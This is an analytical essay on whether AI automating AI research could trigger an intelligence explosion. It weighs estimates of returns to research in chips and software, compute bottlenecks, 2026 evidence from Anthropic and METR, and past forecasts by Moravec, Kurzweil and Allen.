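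A deeper problem is whether research effort caused the progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-examined Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy and could not statistically reject the hypothesis that effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues think similar criticism applies to the other cases. The chip data are even less informative, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress, which leaves no variation for effort to explain. Chip progress clearly required engineers, but we cannot tell from the data how much faster chips would have improved with twice as many.

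Help from other fields may also have inflated r. If a discovery in materials science improved chips at no cost to chip companies, the calculation counts the improvement as the work of their own researchers. A chip industry that relied only on its own automated researchers would have to do without such discoveries or fund the research itself.

### The slowdown, design costs and factories

The assumption of steady doubling fits the 2010s badly. When progress and effort both grow steadily, r is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of the technology. If effort doubles every ten years, r falls below 1 once the technology takes more than ten years to double. The table applies this rule to slower measures of progress from the engineering and cost records. Its last column assumes that effort doubles every five years, as it did at Intel.

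| Measure of progress | Doubling time | r, effort doubling every 10 years | r, effort doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 years | 5 | 2.5 |
| Intel's transistor density, 2002–2012 | 2.9 years | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Intel desktop processors on single integer tasks, 2005–2016 | 4.4 years | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Intel's transistors per dollar, 14 to 10 nm | About 7 years | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| TSMC's logic density, 2023–2025 | At least 7.6 years | 1.3 or less | 0.7 or less |
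| TSMC's logic density, 2025–2028 (planned) | Up to 11 years | 0.9 or more | 0.5 or more |

Under the ten-year assumption, r fell during the slowdown but stayed above 1 in the 2010s. By the mid-2020s, density gains alone put it close to the threshold. The later rows are less reliable, because Bloom and colleagues' effort data stop in 2014 and a ratio taken over two or three years can easily mislead.

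Returns to research look much higher for chips built for parallel work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that, between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing on GPUs halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The corresponding figure for computing hardware over a longer period is about seven. Forethought warns that both figures may be too high. The GPU figure also includes gains from changes in chip design, some of which engineers can make only once.

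Rising design costs point to a lower r. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose about ninefold between 2004 and 2014, doubling about every 3.2 years. If the industry's total effort had grown that fast, r would have been about 1.6 at the pace of Moore's law and 1.1 at the pace at which Intel actually increased transistor density. These estimates are probably too low, because companies responded by designing fewer advanced chips, and each design contained many more transistors. In addition, most chip designers don't work on making transistors smaller.

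Factory costs reduce what research achieves for the buyer, though they don't count as research. Even in the better decades, the cost of processing a given area of silicon was rising, by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998 according to Flamm. Manufacturers largely offset this increase by raising the share of chips that worked.

Factories also limit what an automated loop could do, because chip research needs laboratories, test wafers and production lines as well as ideas. AI systems that design chips faster do not by themselves add any of these physical resources.

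### Returns to software research

Software needs no factories, but its r is harder to estimate, partly because measuring a program's efficiency takes some modelling. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues converted playing strength into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as a halving of the computing needed. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. The estimates changed substantially depending on how Erdil and colleagues treated such jumps and other random variation.

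Forethought gathers estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
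| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate in the last row is especially rough. It divides the median improvement across families of algorithms, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees. Image recognition is closer to modern AI, but its range still extends below 1. Forethought also mentions a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that suggested an equal or higher value for language models.

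Forethought then raises its estimate for two reasons. Better prompts, fine-tuning and surrounding software multiply the gains from better training, and efficiency measures don't capture entirely new abilities. Each effect could raise r by up to a factor of two. Forethought's best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed. These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the second range includes values above and below the threshold.

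Economists who build forecasting models face the same uncertainty. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 (λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32) and allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in β. If AI systems supplied all the research effort, these values would give a growth exponent of 1.08. Each doubling would then take only about 5% less time than the one before, so the acceleration from an r of 1.25 can be hard to notice at first.

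Research effort is hard to define in software too. For chess programs, it could mean only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrow count usually grows much faster in a young field because it starts from so few people. Using it therefore makes r look smaller. They also warn that counting researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

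### Software progress needs experiments

AI researchers usually cannot tell whether a new training method works by reasoning alone, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, with the rest used for experiments and other training. Past software progress may therefore have depended as much on the growing supply of chips as on the growing number of researchers.

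Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power for experiments as research effort. In their 2026 calibration, the number of staff at leading companies and the computing power for experiments each roughly triple every year, and the efficiency of AI algorithms also triples. Effort and efficiency grow at about the same rate, so r is about 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only pretraining, the long first phase of training, and others cover the whole process. If effort triples each year, these estimates give values of r from 0.8 to 2.1.

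This r describes what happens when people, AI systems and chips all increase together. If the number of chips is fixed, only research labour can increase. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, and that these shares stay constant. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26%. An r of 1 for all inputs becomes an r of one third for labour, well below the threshold.

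More efficient software could cancel this penalty. If a better algorithm halves the computing each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments would then grow as software improves, and the full r would apply again. But if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones, they may use the freed computing for larger models, and the number of useful experiments may not rise.

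### Can more labour replace computing power?

The assumption of constant spending shares may itself be too generous to labour. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that companies use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. For labour L and computing power for experiments E, a common formula for research effort R is

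R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above 1, labour is a good substitute for computing power, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the case of constant shares. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however much labour is added. Starting from one unit of each input, unlimited labour could raise effort at most 16-fold when σ is 0.8, twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is 0.

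Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. In their basic model, the two were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, their estimate of σ fell to about 0.

The same behaviour can be explained differently under the two models. A company that buys far more computing power as it gets cheaper seems to be replacing labour with chips, but if each experiment has grown correspondingly larger, it may be buying the extra power just to keep its researchers supplied with experiments. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of research computing and wages are limited. Cunningham and colleagues, who include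 both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought gives several reasons to think researchers could get around a shortage of chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. A large supply of AI labour could also catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run once the answer is clear. These savings seem plausible, but some may come only once, because an AI system that already avoids every wasted experiment cannot save more by being more careful.

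People can set a ceiling even when computing power is unlimited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the highest possible research capacity when AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the remainder:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, and σ here is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity can reach at most 100 times that of the people alone when σ is 0.5, and barely more than 10 times when σ is close to 0. Automating 99% of the tasks raises the limit for σ = 0.5 to 10,000 times, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the work suggests.

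### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Chips may limit software progress even if experiments do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Over five years, these rates compound to factors of about 8 and 98. If these estimates are right, a developer with a small, fixed supply of computing power would have missed much of the measured progress.

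Another result from Cunningham and colleagues fits this less well. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model far smaller than the leading ones. "Small" may not mean the same size in both cases, and many enthusiasts have worked on this target. Still, the result suggests that researchers can make fast progress at a fixed scale when they try, which would matter if chips became scarce.

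### The strength of the loop in 2026

Progress can accelerate without full automation, but only if better AI systems raise research effort enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the required increase using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep the loop going, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

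The best available figure is lower. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the leading Claude model scored 16 points more than one from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate and applied to all research, productivity would rise by only 9% per point, which is why Cunningham and colleagues put AI research below the threshold.

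That conclusion depends heavily on r. At 9% per point, the loop crosses the threshold if r is above about 1.8. The fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, implies an r of 2.1, which would put the loop just above the threshold. But the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and productivity on engineering tasks is only part of research effort. Effort has also probably grown faster since the data behind these estimates were collected, because companies run more AI systems for research, and faster growth in effort would lower r.

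## Observations and experiments inside AI research

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors, but their effect on the speed of that work is harder to establish. Companies count the code that AI writes, and employees estimate how much more they get done with it. Experimenters compare work with and without AI, and one outside organisation has measured the pace of progress inside a leading company.

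### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported that AI wrote a few per cent of the code the company approved for use in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human supervision, and by August it did 26%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They also quote Google as reporting that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

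OpenAI published a different measure, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

These figures show that AI now does much of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking results. If AI did all the coding and the other work went no faster, the engineer could get at most twice as much done. Time spent instructing the AI and reviewing its code would reduce the gain.

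Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

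### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Kwa is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, though some colleagues there disagree with his conclusions. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code raises research output by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times.

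The answer depends little on the elasticity of substitution σ, which describes how easily extra code can replace other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time.

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

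When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers shift their time from coding to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. When σ is high, they spend almost all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same increase in code.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa cites a 2025 METR trial in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps least with the most important code, research output then rises by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08. People also write code they would not have bothered to write before, such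 as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. However, the model leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

Research also needs computing power, so a laboratory whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done speeds up by less than 2.5 times. Kwa assumes that overall research speed is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Multiplying their output by 2.83 would then make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace would take about 3.5 times the output. His estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress.

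### Trials and surveys of developers

METR's 2025 study of open-source developers is the best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools. METR randomly selected the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which dated from early 2025, around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

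Although the trial is a poor guide to how useful AI was by late 2026, it gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, and most of the newer evidence consists of such impressions. METR could not run a similar trial with newer tools because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. That reluctance suggests the tools had become more useful, though the developers in the 2025 trial also thought AI was helping them.

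| Who was asked | When | Self-reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff | March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff using the best unreleased model | October 2026 | About 12 times |

The last two rows come from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

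The increase over time is probably more informative than any single figure. In the 2025 trial, people overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrated theirs by the same factor throughout, the corrected gain would have risen from 2.7-fold in March to 8-fold in October, still a threefold increase. But nobody knows whether people exaggerate by a constant factor, and the people and questions changed between the surveys.

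### AI systems working alone

Tests of AI systems on research tasks do not rely on self-reports. AI does best when a task has a score that it can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours. The same models often failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still could not complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

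Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 were about equal to the humans, making the better decision half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time. This is a real advantage in individual decisions, but a research project depends on a long series of them, and an early mistake can waste the work that follows.

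AI has been less successful at whole research projects. In an early demonstration, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in doing it. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the study, expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model.

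Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software. Chan and colleagues note that better chips usually take years to reach production, so the AI systems of 2026 cannot yet have done much to improve the chips that trained them. Any help they give chip designers would appear in hardware trends several years later, while more efficient software can affect the next training run.

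### An outside assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI itself is improving faster. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026), they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

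METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to the period before October 2025 and another to the period after, then divided the second by the first.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
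| METR, across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The choice of models and method matters a lot. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the drop to 1.4 among the assessment's important limitations. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index may also favour Anthropic's strengths. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's original, though he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. Those tasks are also the most relevant to a feedback loop in AI research.

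A single jump can also look like faster growth. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit one jump with Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, redraws the graph and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Only a growth rate that keeps rising would suggest self-sustaining acceleration, and about a year of data since the change is too little to tell whether the rate is still rising or has settled at a higher level.

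### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly helped people with their work. According to METR, it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

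Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Ruling out training compute still leaves several possible causes besides AI, including more staff, more computing power for experiments and a run of good ideas. METR saw internal evidence about these, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

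Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

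KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

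METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and progress on other work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

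In the assessment, METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training, of data, or of new algorithms would seriously obstruct AI progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted much of the detail.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

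If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives the following argument:

1. Progress in AI comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra puts the factor at 2 to 3.
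2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, AI has to multiply labour by still more, perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This weakly supports both figures, since METR gives the polls little weight and Cotra's answer is sensitive to the second step. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 instead of one half, that step gives 3.5 to 7.4 times.

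Cotra's 10-fold figure is also far above the 2.5-fold gain that Kwa estimated in July. Part of the gap may reflect real progress, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The two figures also differ in scope, since Kwa's covers only help with code, while Cotra's is the total gain needed to explain METR's result.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

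In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises 9% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that requirement, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The 9% gain per point is an average since February 2025, when studies had not yet established that AI helped engineers at all. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain behind the estimate had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the gain per point over those eight would have been 19%, which is above the threshold. However, the fourfold figure is probably too high.

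The writer Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At 9% per point, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. His chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement is probably more about the numbers than the theory.

Assumptions don't have to be extreme to give a result close to Naam's estimate. The table shows the strength of the loop when r (the returns to research) is 1. The threshold for the loop's strength is also 1. The third row uses Kwa's productivity estimate and accounts for labour being only part of research effort. The last column is explained below.

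| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, applied to all effort | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 2.5-fold productivity, applied to all effort | 6% | 0.37 | 1.6 times |
| 2.5-fold productivity, with an exponent of 0.55 | 3% | 0.20 | 1.3 times |
| Naam's estimate | 1.5 to 3% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 times |

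A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own still speeds up progress, because each gain from outside inputs leads to further, smaller gains. If the loop's strength is 0.5, half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, a gain of 1 leads to another of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. In general, such a loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − strength), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it.

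METR's result fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate better than Naam's. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1.8, which implies a loop strength of about 0.44. With the same 80% share, the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, implies 0.19, which is within Naam's range. The high end, a threefold acceleration, implies 0.62. These figures are rough because the formula gives the eventual effect, so a loop that doubled the pace within a year would have to be stronger. The loop could be weaker if companies also began to add staff or computing power for experiments more quickly. A loop above the threshold would also double the pace before growth became faster still.

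Naam argued in September that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's findings have since undermined that argument, at least for Anthropic, whose newest models were not public when he wrote. His other objections still stand, including that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

There is less evidence that the gain per point has risen since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate. The productivity gain reported by staff rose from fourfold in March to 12-fold in October. On the trend line that dprkay discusses, the index rises by about 29 points a year, or 17 points in those seven months, so reported productivity rose by only about 7% per point. The comparison mixes different surveys and two versions of the index, so the true figure could be higher, but the self-reports alone do not show that the loop is above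 the threshold.

METR's result also makes the value of r less certain. Cunningham and colleagues' method of estimating r works only while progress is steady, and they did not expect it to work if AI began to change the pace. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the gain per point, which does not rely on self-reports. Older research implies that a one-point improvement in a model is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies of it. How much this adds to research depends on the share of a company's research spending that goes on running AI systems. If that share is 10%, each point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3%, the same as Naam's range. The share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. No company publishes it, though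 OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising fast.

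## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion and what they assumed about hardware

Early forecasts of human-level AI were based largely on computer prices. Forecasters estimated the computing power of a human brain, extrapolated prices to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable, and assumed that suitable software would be ready by then. A slower fall in prices therefore directly delays the predicted date. Later forecasters treated spending and software as separate inputs, so the same slowdown delays their dates much less.

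### Moravec's brain for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the nerve tissue in the eye that detects light:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
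3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.
4. Machines with human-like abilities will make economic sense once that much computing costs about $1,000.
5. At the pace of the late 1990s, this will happen in the 2020s.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by size. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, which the largest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The check is nearly circular, because Moravec reconciled the two figures by assuming that Kasparov's brain worked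 at only one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess.

The price step proved more accurate. If a supercomputer of 1998 delivered 3 million MIPS for $20 million, $1,000 bought 150 MIPS, and the target was about 19 doublings away. Moravec thought computer performance was then doubling every 12 months, a pace that would have reached the target by 2017. The 18-month pace he gave for the 1980s would have reached it in 2027. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowdown. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion single-precision operations per second, or 52 trillion per $1,000. That is about half of Moravec's target, if one operation counts as one instruction.

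Moravec argued that software would keep up, citing thirty years of robot vision. Programs running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and programs running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Text recognition had also moved from hand-built rules to learning from examples as computers passed 100 MIPS. The pattern broadly continued when neural networks advanced quickly after GPUs made them practical to train.

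Moravec was most clearly wrong about spending. He saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper computers. Developers instead bought far more computers. Moravec's own paper helps to explain this, because he noted that a large computer can train a program once and every copy is then fully educated. A company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to spend heavily on training the first one.

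Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of brain-level hardware for a forecast of human-level AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Moravec with predicting in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, but other readers find in his 1988 book only a forecast that personal computers would match the brain's computing power by about 2028.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known dates come from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. Brain scans would yield working models of the brain by the mid-2020s. By 2029, computers would converse as well as people do and so pass the Turing test. The singularity would follow in 2045. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor for a change too radical for present-day people to comprehend,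 not for infinite growth.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2022, $1,000 spent on an RTX 4090 bought about a 190th of the computing power he had forecast for 2020. Measuring performance with shorter number formats narrows the gap but does not close it.

In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology was doubling its price-performance every year and would improve a billionfold in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives only a 34-million-fold gain. A billionfold gain takes 30 doublings, or one every ten months on average, so his forecast required the doubling time to keep shrinking.

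Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, and concludes that the world is on schedule. That is a doubling every 16 months. If the amount had doubled every year, it would have grown about 260,000 times. At the pace he reports, a billionfold gain takes 40 years instead of 25.

His date for human-level AI has nevertheless held up better than his reasoning. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, not by scanning brains, and some forecasters now expect AI to surpass human researchers before 2029. His date may prove right because his errors cancelled out, since hardware improved more slowly than he assumed but there was an easier route to the software.

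### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in October 2011 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

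Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the brain becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more, because each discovery reveals more to explain. In Jones's equation, this amounts to a high β. The objection does not depend on a hardware slowdown.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. He also argued that software was improving exponentially and that the genome holds too little information for the brain's design to be as intricate as Allen supposed. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, arguing that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning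 then shapes.

The genome argument limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can still produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people studied the game for centuries without mastering it. Slow progress in neuroscience did little to hold AI back, because developers largely avoided the problem of understanding the brain by building systems from scratch, though they still understand those systems poorly.

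### How much a slowdown delays a forecast

Suppose a forecast requires computing to become 1,000 times cheaper. If the price falls tenfold every four years, the rate AI Impacts estimated for the quarter-century before 2015, the wait is 12 years. If it falls tenfold every twelve years, which is within AI Impacts' range for the 2010s, the wait is 36 years. At the 49% annual improvement Epoch AI measured for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, the wait is about 17 years.

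The slowdown matters much less if the forecast requires 1,000 times as much effective computing, because developers can also raise it by spending more or using better algorithms. The table uses recent growth rates of 3.5-fold a year for training costs, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and about threefold a year for algorithmic improvement, from an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues.

| What grows besides computing per dollar | Tenfold every 4 years | Tenfold every 12 years | Delay from the slowdown |
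|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 36 years | 24 years |
| Spending, by a single factor of 100 | 4 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| Algorithms, threefold a year | 4.1 years | 5.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Spending, 3.5-fold a year | 3.8 years | 4.8 years | 1 year |
| Spending and algorithms at those rates | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 4 months |

Slow hardware still makes training more expensive, even when it barely moves the date. In the row where only spending grows alongside price-performance, spending on a training run would rise from $1 billion today to about $110 billion by the end with fast hardware, or about $400 billion with slow hardware. If investors refuse to spend more than $100 billion, much of the delay returns.

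The table also treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. If a shortage of chips for experiments also slows algorithms, the delay grows.

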